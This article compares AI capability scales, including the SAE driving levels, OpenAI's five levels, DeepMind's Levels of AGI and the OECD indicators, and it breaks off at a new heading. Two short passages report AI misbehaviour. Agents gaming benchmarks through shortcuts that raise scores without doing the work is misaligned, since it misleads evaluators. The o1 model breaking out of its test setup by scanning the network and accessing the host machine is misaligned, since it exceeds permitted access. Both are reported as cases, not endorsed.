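# How AI capability scales define levels of autonomous action and of invention

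## What a capability scale is made of

An AI capability scale is an ordered set of described levels with a rule for placing AI systems on it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) have each published one, and academic researchers have proposed others for narrower purposes. The low levels usually concern conversation and solving set problems, while the higher levels concern acting for long periods without supervision and producing new science or technology. Companies cite these levels when they describe their progress, and some have promised to add safeguards once a system reaches a particular level.

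Judging a developer's claim that its system is an "agent" or an "innovator", both terms from OpenAI's scale, which runs from chatbots to organizations, requires a definition of the term. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of evaluation methods, found no widely accepted definition of "agent" and quotes two leading developers who stress different things. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", so the test is whether the system completes the task. Anthropic's definition requires that language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", which a system could do while still failing at most of what it tries. The most useful working definition for comparing scales draws on both and treats an agent as an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and reacting to results.

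To check a claim of this kind, a reader has to identify the scale's five components, some of which may be unstated: the thing rated, the dimension it is rated on, the descriptions of the levels, the evidence accepted, and the rule that turns evidence into a level. The thing rated may be a bare model, a model with its harness (the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions), or a product as customers receive it, with its usage limits and approval steps. The dimension may be the difficulty of the tasks, their breadth, or the share of the work that people still do. Two readers can agree on every level description and still place the same system differently, because one accepts a company demonstration and the other wants an independent test, or because one requires success on nearly every attempt and the other on only half.

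### Driving automation as a worked example

The best-known scale of this kind is the six levels of driving automation that SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued in 2014 in its J3016 standard. A feature's level depends on who watches the road, who takes over when the system cannot continue, and in which conditions the feature works. The table condenses the 2021 version of *J3016*.

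| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A user who stays ready | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
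| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A driving-automation level applies to a feature while it is switched on. The same car may have cruise control at Level 1 and a traffic-jam feature at Level 3, so "a Level 3 car" has no exact meaning.

The levels of driving automation describe how work is divided between person and system, but they also mix in the conditions of use. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), an earlier edition of the standard, concedes that role and conditions are separate matters and that it merges them "for simplicity". As a result, a higher level does not always require more capable technology. A Level 3 feature that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads needs far more capable technology than the airport shuttles that have run at Level 4 on enclosed tracks for decades. An accurate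 description therefore gives both the level and the "operational design domain", meaning the roads, speeds, weather and places for which the maker designed the feature.

The level descriptions come in a long and a short form. The current edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) has new one-line descriptors. At Level 3, a human must drive after an alert or an evident malfunction, and at Level 4, no human needs to drive to reduce the risk. SAE International warns that these descriptors are not the definitions.

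J3016 differs most from what a newcomer would expect in its evidence and its rule. The rule consists of five questions: whether the system handles steering or speed, whether it handles both at once, whether it also detects and responds to events, whether it also takes over in a failure, and whether it works only in some conditions. The answers come from the maker's design intent, and the evidence is the maker's own knowledge of how it designed, developed and tested the feature. The 2018 version of J3016 states that no complete set of tests could establish a level, and that levels are "assigned, rather than measured". A Level 5 feature therefore stays at Level 5 even if it meets a road it cannot drive. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car still counts as the person ready to take over. A prototype designed for Level 4 remains at Level 4 even while a test driver supervises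 every mile.

American regulators accepted this arrangement. Under the federal policy of September 2016, manufacturers determine their own level and the road-safety agency tells them if it disagrees, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*. Design intent is a reasonable basis for a standard that mainly settles who does what in the car. It would be a poor basis for claiming that a system is an innovator, because a developer's intention that a system make discoveries doesn't show whether it makes any.

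Carmakers have also shown that people bend a scale once its numbers help to sell products. SAE International rules out fractional levels because a system either can always take over when needed or sometimes relies on the driver. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that Chinese manufacturers advertised "L2.9 smart driving" anyway. In October 2025, a family of three died in a crash in which the driver had let go of the wheel for about 13 seconds. Investigators blamed distraction and over-reliance on the assistance feature. China's industry ministry has since issued mandatory standards that give manufacturers some of the legal responsibility at Levels 3 and 4. SAE International meant its levels only as descriptions, but the rule for assigning them matters much more once liability depends on them.

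### Older scales and what AI scales took from them

Ranking machines by what they leave to people is older than the driving levels. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles, set out ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the human does everything. At the next, the computer offers a full set of alternatives. Around the middle, it proposes a single action and carries it out if the human approves or, one level higher, unless the human vetoes it in time. At the top, it decides and acts without consulting anyone. Several of the upper levels differ only in how much the computer reports afterwards. None of the ten depends on how well the computer decides, so a machine that chose at random could still be at level ten.

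Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, refined the idea by asking which functions of a system designers should automate and how far to automate each one. In their model, a system can have a high level of automation for gathering information and a low level for acting on it. They also argued that automation changes the human's work and can add new coordination demands, so a higher level does not necessarily reduce the person's effort.

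Scales of AI autonomy inherit this practice of ranking systems by how much the human still does, and some borrow explicitly from the driving levels. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025), for example, applies them to artificial agents. The field also adopted J3016's format of a few numbered and named levels, which officials and journalists can repeat.

NASA, the US space agency, developed technology readiness levels from the 1970s onwards for a different problem, judging whether a technology was mature enough to fly. The usual version has nine levels. At level 1, researchers have observed and reported the basic principles. At the middle levels, a component has worked in a laboratory and then in conditions similar to those of real use. At level 9, the complete system has worked on a real mission. Each level specifies the evidence needed to reach it, so a technology cannot advance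 on design intent alone. The scale measures maturity rather than power, so even a ballpoint pen is at level 9. AI scales that require a demonstration in real use as well as a test-set score follow the same logic, though they may not have been modelled on NASA's.

### Capability, autonomy and permission

J3016 avoids the word "autonomous". It notes that robotics researchers had long used the word for systems with both the "ability and authority" to make decisions independently, and that it was later used more loosely for all kinds of automation. Separating ability from authority is useful for AI systems too. Capability is what a system can do when it has suitable tools and a fair attempt. Permission is how much its owner allows it to do unsupervised. Autonomy is how far the system actually gets through its work without human decisions or corrections.

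Mirsky's example of a grammar checker shows the difference between capability and permission. Such tools often apply the rules better than the people who use them, but a typical one changes nothing until the writer approves. Conversely, a careless company could give a mediocre agent the password to its payment system and remove the approval step. Autonomy depends on both capability and permission, so it is hard to use as evidence of either. An agent that stops for approval every few minutes may be unable to continue alone or may have a cautious owner, and one that runs all night may be very good or may be unsupervised.

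If a harness doesn't let a model run its code, even a model that writes excellent code will make mistakes it could have caught. A score therefore measures a model and its harness together, and two scores are hard to compare when both the model and the harness have changed. Lassiter and Bent describe one attempt to fix this, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard by Kapoor and colleagues, which tests agents on nine benchmarks with a common harness. The project also uses automated tools to analyze the agents' logs, because agents often find shortcuts that raise the score without doing the work.

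Many level descriptions also rely on a human baseline, the measured performance or working time of people on the same task. J3016 makes a similar comparison at Level 5, where the system must drive in all conditions that a human driver can manage, so it need not drive through a white-out snowstorm that would stop a person. But SAE International did not measure drivers to set this requirement, and "what a human can manage" is less precise than it sounds. For AI systems, the choice of people can change the result by a whole level, because novices, ordinary professionals and the best specialists in a field perform very differently. The same specialist also performs very differently when given a month instead of an hour.

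### Ranks without distances

AI capability scales are, at best, ordinal. An ordinal scale ranks its levels but doesn't define the distance between them, just as the finishing order of a race doesn't include the times. If a developer's systems moved from the second level to the third in a year, that isn't enough to predict how long the fourth will take. "Halfway to level four" is also meaningless unless someone has defined a way to measure progress between the levels.

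Ranking the levels is itself a substantive claim. The 2018 version of J3016 calls its levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers serve as names and that Level 4 is not better than Level 3. A scale that places invention above independent action implies that any system at the upper level can also do what the lower one requires. But a search program might find a new mathematical construction after mathematicians have set up the problem for it, and still be unable to book a train ticket. The scale must then either exclude the program from the upper level despite its invention, or include a system that doesn't meet the requirements of the lower level. This problem probably arises because the scale combines two dimensions, action and invention, into one. Lassiter and Bent separate five dimensions for agents alone (interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed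 behaviour, and coherence over time), and a system may be strong on one and weak on another.

### Why conversation tests cannot settle the higher levels

In a conversation test, an examiner asks a question and grades the reply. This works fairly well for knowledge and set problems, because the examiner knows the answer and can grade each reply on its own.

Action is different because each step changes the situation for the next one. If an agent gets 99% of its steps right, and any error ruins the task, it will finish a ten-step task about 90% of the time and a hundred-step task about 37% of the time (0.99^100). Real agents sometimes notice and repair their errors, but some errors, such as deleting a file, may be impossible to repair. Testers therefore can't work out the success rate on long tasks from the quality of single replies, and have to run the agent on those tasks.

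In one test of tool use that Lassiter and Bent survey, Vyatkin and colleagues count a response as correct when the agent calls the right tool with the right settings, or correctly calls none. This is still close to an exam, because it can show that an agent picks the right tools without showing that a long chain of such calls gets the job done. Navigation benchmarks come closer to testing action. An agent scores zero if it never reaches the goal. Otherwise, its score is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route it took, so an agent that arrives after travelling twice the necessary distance scores 0.5. The score depends on what the agent did in the environment, not on how well it describes its route.

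The navigation tester knows the shortest route, but a judge of inventions has no such answer key, since a problem with a known answer cannot yield a new one. The judge has to establish that the result is correct, by a checked proof or a repeated experiment, and then assess its novelty and significance, which people easily confuse. Novelty is whether the result was previously unknown, either to the system or to everyone. Significance is how much it matters to experts in the field. The product of two random fifty-digit numbers is very probably new to the world but has no significance. A system that rediscovers an important theorem absent from its training data has done something impressive but has not advanced mathematics. Literature searches help with judging novelty, though they can miss an obscure precedent, and experts may need years to agree on significance.

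Human help is even harder to detect from the result alone. Someone who reads only the final paper cannot tell whether a person chose the problem, or picked the one attempt that worked after many had failed.

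## OpenAI's five levels, from chatbots to organizations

In July 2024, OpenAI introduced its staff to a five-level scale for tracking the company's progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). The levels are chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

### How the scale became public

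The all-hands meeting took place on 9 July and Bloomberg reported it on 11 July, according to PYMNTS, an online business publication. Most of what outsiders know comes from Bloomberg's report, *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving*. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg about the meeting and said that executives had placed the company on level 1, close to level 2. An unnamed person told Bloomberg that OpenAI had also demonstrated a research project using GPT-4 that the company thought showed human-like reasoning. The Decoder attributes the claim about level 2 to an unnamed source too, but Bloomberg attributes it to the spokesperson.

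Bloomberg described the scale as a work in progress. OpenAI's executives and other senior leaders had written it. They planned to collect comments from employees, investors and the board, and might change the levels.

Bloomberg reproduced an OpenAI document that defines each level in one line, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists those lines. Bloomberg's article gives longer definitions and presents the added details as part of OpenAI's scale, but it doesn't state whether they came from the document, the spokesperson or someone else.

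| Level | One-line definition in the document | Detail in Bloomberg's article |
|---|---|---|
| 1, chatbots | AI with conversational language | The kind of AI available in July 2024 |
| 2, reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Does basic problem-solving tasks as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools |
| 3, agents | Systems that can take actions | Can spend several days acting on a user's behalf |
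| 4, innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Can come up with new innovations |
| 5, organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | None |

### What levels 3, 4 and 5 leave open

The one-line definition of level 3 is so broad that a program that books a meeting would satisfy it. The phrase "several days" in Bloomberg's article makes it more demanding, but could refer to elapsed time or to an amount of work. An agent that checks a share price every hour for a week acts for several days but does little work. Another might take forty minutes to rewrite a program, a task that would take a skilled engineer most of a week. The definition also doesn't specify a success rate or a domain, and without a domain it is unclear whether an agent that works well only on software belongs at level 3.

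The levels are just as unclear about how much supervision an agent needs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a 2024 interview for Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future* that level 3 systems can do longer tasks, interacting many times with an environment and asking people for help when needed. This description sets no limit on the number of requests, so an agent that stops every ten minutes qualifies, as does one that stops once a day. Axios also pointed out that none of the levels mentions AI acting on its own initiative. A level 3 agent may work alone for days, but it works on a goal that somebody gave it.

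The two versions of the level 4 definition differ. "Aid in invention" could cover a chatbot that helps an engineer search old patents, or even ordinary design software, while "come up with new innovations" requires the system to originate something. Altman's description in the Y Combinator interview is closer to the second version. He compared an innovator to a scientist who explores a poorly understood phenomenon over a long period and works it out. This comparison adds a requirement of sustained work, which neither published version contains. None of the three descriptions specifies who chooses the problem, whether success in a single field is enough, or whether the result must be new to everyone and matter to experts.

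An example from the same interview shows that whether a system counts as level 4 can depend on how the level is read. The interviewer, Garry Tan, who heads the start-up investor Y Combinator, described a project from a recent hackathon. A young company had combined its computer-aided design software with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, to improve an aircraft wing profile step by step. The first design would not have flown, and the last had what Tan called a competitive amount of lift. Tan thought this sounded like level 4. Altman replied that he had expected the step from level 3 to level 4 to need substantial new ideas, but that this demonstration and a few others had convinced him that existing models could already produce a great deal of innovation. Tan is right if level 4 only requires AI to "aid in invention", but the project offers little evidence of level 4 on the stricter reading,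 because a competitive wing profile need not be a new one, and people had built the design software and chosen the problem.

Altman called level 5, the work of an innovator at the scale of a whole company, "slightly amorphous." Organizations as different as a corner shop and a pharmaceutical company require very different work, and the definition doesn't specify whether the AI must do all of it, including physical work, or only most of it. Altman and Tan went on to discuss companies with billions of dollars in revenue and perhaps one employee. If that employee makes three decisions a week, the definition doesn't settle whether the AI is doing the work of an organization.

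Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, has instead described level 5 by its structure. In an interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Mark Chen on GPT-5's reasoning leap, tool use* (2025), he spoke of specialized agents that collaborate towards shared goals, as the parts of a company do. But agents can cooperate closely and still fail at the job, so this structure isn't evidence that the work gets done. Cooperation doesn't distinguish level 5 from level 3 either, since Altman had included agents "working together" in his description of level 3.

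A published test could settle many of these questions, but OpenAI's scale came without one. In October 2024, Miles Brundage, who was leaving his post as OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that his team had been "fleshing out" the framework and that he hoped he and OpenAI would soon publish a related paper. OpenAI does not appear to have since published that paper or a test for any of the five levels.

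### Which level OpenAI has claimed

In July 2024, OpenAI claimed to be on level 1 and close to level 2, and showed an accompanying demonstration only to its staff. On 18 September, days after OpenAI released a preview of o1, Altman said at a T-Mobile event that the model's reasoning was taking OpenAI to the beginning of level 2. He added that level 2 "enables level three relatively quickly", as Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024) reported.

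His wording soon became firmer. At OpenAI's developer conference on 1 October, which Willison (2024) covered live and reviewed in *OpenAI DevDay*, Altman said the company had "clearly got to level two" with o1. A commentary video, *OpenAI: 'We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning'* (2024), includes the clip. At the time, the public had only preview versions of the model. In the Y Combinator interview, released in November, he repeated that OpenAI thought it had reached level 2 and predicted that level 3 would come faster than people expected.

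The public evidence for level 2 was suggestive but thin. The commentary video collects favourable reports from scientists, including a mathematics professor who got a new, correct proof from the smaller version of o1 in 43 seconds and found it more elegant than the human one. It also mentions GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which doctoral-level scholars average about 60%. Such a test resembles the comparison in Bloomberg's description of level 2, but OpenAI had not named GPQA or any other test as the requirement.

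The o1 preview did less well on SciCode, a benchmark in which models write code for real research problems, solving 7.7% of them. The video's presenter thought SciCode suited a level 4 system better than a level 2 one. He may be right that the problems are too hard for level 2, but they are an odd test of invention, because all have known solutions and some reproduce methods from Nobel Prize-winning studies. If no test is assigned to a level, a supporter of the claim can always say that a bad result came from a test of a higher level.

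Since 2025, OpenAI's research leaders have spoken directly about agents and discovery. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said there was "significant evidence" that models can discover novel insights (The Decoder, *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models*). *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (Pachocki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger goal, an automated researcher that can generate new ideas with economic value. By June 2026, Chen thought that people in many professions had noticed agents doing long and meaningful work for them. He told Latent Space in *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026) that it was "no longer a surprise" when models contributed new results in mathematics and the hard sciences.

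These remarks don't amount to claims that OpenAI has reached levels 3 and 4. Pachocki's "novel insights" would satisfy "aid in invention" but might fall well short of Altman's scientist who works for a long period on something nobody understands. The remarks were also made in interviews, and listeners can't check them without the underlying results. OpenAI gave more to examine in September 2026, when it said it had built an "automated research intern" and, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports, published measurements of its own research work. Those measurements cover only AI research.

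Chen also described why a test for each level would be hard to maintain. He told Latent Space that the field was in an "evals crisis", because models have reached the top of the best-known benchmarks and few good ones remain. A developer can also raise a model's score by training it heavily on problems that resemble a benchmark, without improving it much elsewhere. OpenAI therefore also watches how its models perform for customers, including how long a task they can handle in coding and mathematics. This may well be better evidence than a benchmark, but outsiders can't inspect it.

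### Objections to the ladder

OpenAI's scale is intended to track progress towards AGI but does not include AGI as a level. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked whether AGI would arrive at level 4, level 5 or an unlisted level 6. The answer mattered commercially because Microsoft's licence at the time covered only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached AGI. Goldman suspected that the vagueness about AGI suited OpenAI.

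OpenAI's people answered, reasonably, that they wanted to stop treating AGI as a single event. Altman said at the developer conference that the word had become overloaded, and Brundage thought it encouraged overly binary thinking. A graded scale helps with that, but it can't replace a threshold in a contract. The Decoder notes that Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed on a financial measure of AGI instead.

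Another objection is that the upper levels describe much more than human-level ability, since no individual can do the work of a large organization. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general domains, and he says a system could achieve this through speed or by combining many smaller intelligences. A level 5 system could fit that definition, and so could a level 4 system that produced innovations beyond any human inventor. Even a level 2 system that matched a doctorate-holder's ability might work many times faster.

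The level descriptions don't require this much, though. People already invent things and run organizations, so a system could reach the top level by matching them, without outperforming anyone. The objection is still useful because it shows that the meaning of "human-level" changes along the scale. Level 2 compares a system with one educated person, while level 5 compares it with an entire staff.

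The order of the levels is harder to defend. Many people work independently for days without a doctorate, and many taxi companies and grocery shops employ no one who has one. There is no obvious reason an AI system would need to pass level 2 before it could work independently for days, or to invent anything before it could run a shop. The order of levels 3 and 4 is open to the same doubt, since the search program finds new mathematics but can't book a train ticket.

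o1 itself didn't fit neatly on its level. During a security test that Axios describes, the software that o1 was meant to attack had stopped running. The model scanned the network, gained access to the machine hosting the test and got the information from there. That is a short piece of independent action by a system that Altman had placed at the beginning of level 2.

Altman called the order a "best guess" about which systems would come when, and such a forecast can be useful even if each level doesn't strictly depend on the one below. His argument that reasoning would make agents possible is plausible, since a system that can't solve a problem in one reply will probably not solve it over three days. But he had forecast a long wait between agents and innovators, and he revised that within months because of a few demonstrations. Goldman thought it just as possible that OpenAI would skip a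 level or two.

The order of the levels is doubtful largely because they mix other dimensions with action and invention. Level 1 is about how a system communicates, level 2 about how hard a problem it can solve, level 3 about acting over time, level 4 about originality, and level 5 about the scale of its work. Google DeepMind researchers had already published a framework in November 2023 that rates such dimensions separately.

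The best defence of a single scale is that OpenAI meant it to communicate a direction of development. Employees and investors can remember five names, and the names convey the company's intended path from systems that answer questions to systems that carry out projects and make discoveries. Rough definitions are good enough for that purpose. But OpenAI also presented the levels as a way to track progress, and Altman has used them to announce that his company had reached one. Those uses need definitions that people outside the company could apply with the same result. Axios worried in 2024 that AI companies might only be moving their "hand-waving" from one set of words to another, and "human-level problem-solving" is about as hard to define as AGI.

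## Scales that separate performance, generality and autonomy

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework rates how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle, and treats the autonomy that people give the system separately. OpenAI, by contrast, chose a single scale. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced the DeepMind framework in *Position* in November 2023 and revised it in September 2025.

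### Six principles for defining AGI

Morris and colleagues started from nine existing definitions of AGI. They liked OpenAI's reference to economically valuable work because it suggests a yardstick. But it may leave out abilities with no clear price, such as emotional intelligence, and it seems to require that somebody actually put the system to work. The comparison led them to six principles:

1. Rate what a system can do, whatever the process behind it. The system need not think like a person or be conscious.
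2. Count both generality and performance. A model that attempts any task but often gets it wrong does not qualify.
3. Require cognitive tasks but not physical ones. Metacognitive abilities, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, are essential.
4. Judge potential, not deployment, because legal or ethical concerns may keep a capable system out of use.
5. Choose tasks that people value in real life, even if they are harder to grade automatically.
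6. Define a series of levels instead of a single endpoint, as the driving-automation levels do.

Judging potential and choosing realistic tasks can conflict. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator, as "expert", but added that it might be only "competent" in practice because most users couldn't write the prompts that would get its best pictures. The result of a test therefore depends on whether the tester recruits skilled prompt writers, which measures the system's potential, or ordinary customers, which measures something closer to its real use. Morris and colleagues recommend tests that approximate real use, which fits poorly with their view that a demonstration of ability is enough.

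### Performance levels and the two columns

The framework has six performance levels and two categories of generality, narrow and general. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples (2023) | General examples (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
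| 1, emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None |
| 3, expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4, exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
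| 5, superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, which for English writing means adults who are literate and fluent in English. Only level 1 uses unskilled people as the comparison.

The placements date from September 2023 and are now outdated, but they show how the rule works. Morris and colleagues rated the language models of the time as emerging AGI overall because they thought the models were competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. The revised paper kept the placements but renamed level 4, previously "virtuoso".

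The definition of expert performance is hard to apply strictly, even in the paper that proposed it. "Levels of AGI" rates DALL-E 2 as expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. But the paper defines expert as at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults, which is a much higher standard than drawing better than most people.

Because the general column has several grades of AGI, the framework can settle some disputes about whether AGI has arrived. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that the leading language models already were AGI. Morris and colleagues match that definition to emerging AGI, and OpenAI's definition to exceptional AGI. Two people who each use a different one of these definitions could agree entirely about what a model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. OpenAI's scale has no level for AGI, and the answer to the question Goldman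 raised about this depends on which definition of AGI one uses.

### What "most tasks" means

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues declined to specify how many tasks count as "most". The number chosen can change a system's level by two. Suppose a system takes ten tests and scores at the following percentiles of skilled adults: 99, 99, 95, 95, 92, 90, 60, 55, 40 and 20. If it must meet a level's threshold on n tests, its nth-highest score determines its level.

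| Tasks that must meet the bar | Deciding score | Resulting level |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 92 | Expert |
| 8 of 10 | 55 | Competent |
| 9 of 10 | 40 | Below competent |
| 10 of 10 | 20 | Below competent |

Morris and colleagues describe the share of tasks a system must pass to earn a rating in three ways. They define a level by "most" tasks, then write that a system that passes "the majority" of a future benchmark can have the rating, and then predict that the required share will be very high but probably not 100%. If a bare majority is enough, the hypothetical system is rated expert. If "very high" means 90%, a figure they mention only as an example, it is not even rated competent.

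Averaging the ten scores doesn't solve the problem. The mean is 74.5, which suggests a comfortably competent system, even though most skilled adults would outperform it on two of the tasks.

A system's rating depends on the list of tasks as much as on the share it must pass. If the tester replaced the system's two worst tasks with two on which it scores at the 99th percentile, the deciding score under the eight-of-ten rule would rise from the 55th percentile to the 90th, and the same system would be rated an expert. Morris and colleagues did not propose a list. They recommended a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, and they acknowledged that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standard benchmark.

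A system's overall level doesn't show how unevenly it performs across tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes AI performance as highly competent in some areas and highly error-prone in others. It argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use, because people can't easily tell where it will fail. It cites a field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar. A customer who knows only the overall level can't predict whether the system will do the next task well. Morris and colleagues suggest that developers publish the mixture of levels along with the overall rating, which would be more useful than the rating itself.

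### Autonomy as a separate choice

Morris and colleagues describe autonomy in a second table, whose levels concern how a person and an AI system share a task. For each level, the last column gives the capability at which they thought people were likely to adopt that arrangement successfully.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Capability that makes it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no AI | The human does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
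| 1, tool | The human controls the task and automates minor parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
| 2, consultant | The AI does a substantial part when a human asks | Summarizing a set of documents | Expert narrow AI or emerging AGI |
| 3, collaborator | Human and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or competent AGI |
| 4, expert | The AI leads, and the human guides it or does subtasks | Advancing scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
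| 5, agent | The AI is fully autonomous | A personal assistant (none in 2023) | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

The level names are easy to confuse. "Expert" is level 3 for performance but level 4 for autonomy, and "agent" is the top autonomy level but the middle level on OpenAI's scale.

In this framework, greater capability "unlocks" a level of autonomy, but a system's designers and users still decide whether to use it. Morris and colleagues note that even when fully self-driving cars are widely available, driving schools will need cars that learners drive themselves, and some enthusiasts will prefer to drive. The autonomy table therefore mostly describes how much people allow a system to do, provided it is capable enough.

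The last column consists of forecasts, and the one for agents looks too strict. Morris and colleagues point out that an emerging AGI may be competent or even expert at some tasks, which could allow more autonomy for those tasks. An agent that only writes software needs to be good at software, not at the 99th percentile on most things people do. The forecast may also be too lenient, because Level 5 depends on the system acting as its users intend without continuous oversight and consulting them when necessary. A high percentile on a set of tasks doesn't show that it will do either. Other researchers have since built scales around the human's role.

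### Where invention fits

Google DeepMind's framework has no separate level for invention. Scientific discovery appears only as the example for autonomy level 4, and creativity is one item in a list of abilities that a future benchmark should test. The search program that can't book a train ticket doesn't fit well on OpenAI's ladder, but DeepMind's framework classes it, like AlphaFold, as a narrow system with a high performance level. However, a high general rating is no evidence that a system can invent, because the system could reach the 90th percentile on most tasks and still fail every task that needs an original idea.

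Protein folding, Morris and colleagues' example of scientific discovery, is also a doubtful fit for level 4, where the AI is supposed to lead. A biologist who uses AlphaFold chooses the protein, submits its sequence and decides what to do with the predicted structure. That looks more like using a consultant, or even a tool. Even if the prediction is essential to a discovery, that doesn't necessarily mean the AI led the work.

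### The OECD's nine ability scales

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, released on 3 June 2025, divide ability into nine separate scales of five levels each. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving information in a web search, while at level 5 an AI system reproduces all aspects of the human ability. The scales are intended for policymakers, who should be able to follow the levels without interpreting test scores themselves.

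According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the scales. They ordered the levels by how difficult the tasks are for AI. They then collected benchmarks, competition results and analyses of particular systems, and judged which level each corresponded to. AI is placed at the highest level where it performs robustly and reliably. This placement describes the state of the art, so a particular product may lack some of the abilities. The experts relied on their own estimates where no good test existed, which was common at the upper levels. Another 25 researchers reviewed the results.

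The evidence is much stronger for some scales than for others. For vision, the OECD's experts sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600 and found half at level 2, three at level 4 and none at level 5. They also rated 32 component skills using the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and, less convincingly, answers from ChatGPT 4o. For metacognition, they estimated how much self-monitoring each question in three benchmarks required and compared the models' results with those estimates. For creativity, they found no comprehensive benchmark and relied on examples.

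| Ability | Placement | Systems behind the placement |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | The most advanced language models |
| Social interaction | 2 | ChatGPT 4o, Sony's AIBO robot |
| Problem solving | 2 | Planning and model-checking programs |
| Creativity | 3 | Generative models, the game-playing system AlphaZero |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2–3 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models |
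| Vision | 3 | Specialized vision applications |
| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots, industrial automation |

The experts finalized these ratings in November 2024, so they are almost two years old. The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026, but its project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed no revised edition in June 2026, and its summary still described the indicators as a beta version in July. The OECD still uses the indicators, though results based on them are only as current as the ratings. In May 2026, it published a measure of how close AI is to the abilities that different occupations require, and found the smallest gaps in routine information processing and administrative work.

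### What the top OECD levels require

At level 5 for creativity, an AI system decides what to create and when, based on its own goals, and its work is as transformative as that of world-class human creators. The examples are a fashion style that dominates the market, an internationally bestselling autobiography and a technology that disrupts existing markets. The level requires both quality and independence in choosing the work, so a system that designed a revolutionary battery because an engineer asked for one would meet only the quality requirement.

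Invention in a weaker sense appears much lower on the same scale. Level 2 requires outputs that are valuable and new, which the OECD likens to useful and non-obvious inventions. One example is a portrait of a present-day head of state in the style of the Dutch masters. Scientific research is an example of level 5 on a different scale, the one for knowledge, learning and memory. The claim that an AI system "can invent" could therefore mean level 2 or level 5.

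Problem solving at level 5 requires a system to identify problems in messy situations as well as solve them. It must combine knowledge from several fields and handle the people involved, for example by detecting bullying or resolving a conflict. A program that could prove difficult theorems but not detect bullying would not reach this level. The OECD's experts had similar difficulty rating language models in 2024, because the models' abilities fell at different levels. They could work on problems in everyday language, which is a level 3 ability, but they were brittle and closer to level 1 in the kinds of problem they could handle.

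Level 5 for social interaction requires a system to fit into any social environment, infer what groups intend and adapt instantly to the most complex situations. It also requires "unlimited" social memory, which no person has, even though level 5 is supposed to represent human ability.

The OECD has no general scale for autonomy. Its robotic intelligence scale comes closest because it covers acting independently in a physical environment, but it doesn't fit an agent that works only with software. The top of the metacognition scale covers part of what such an agent needs, since a system at that level must decide when to delegate or abandon a long task. Separate scales improve on a single ladder because they can show that a system is strong in language and weak in social interaction. But the upper levels of each scale still combine several abilities, and a system may have only some of them.

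### From a level to a profile

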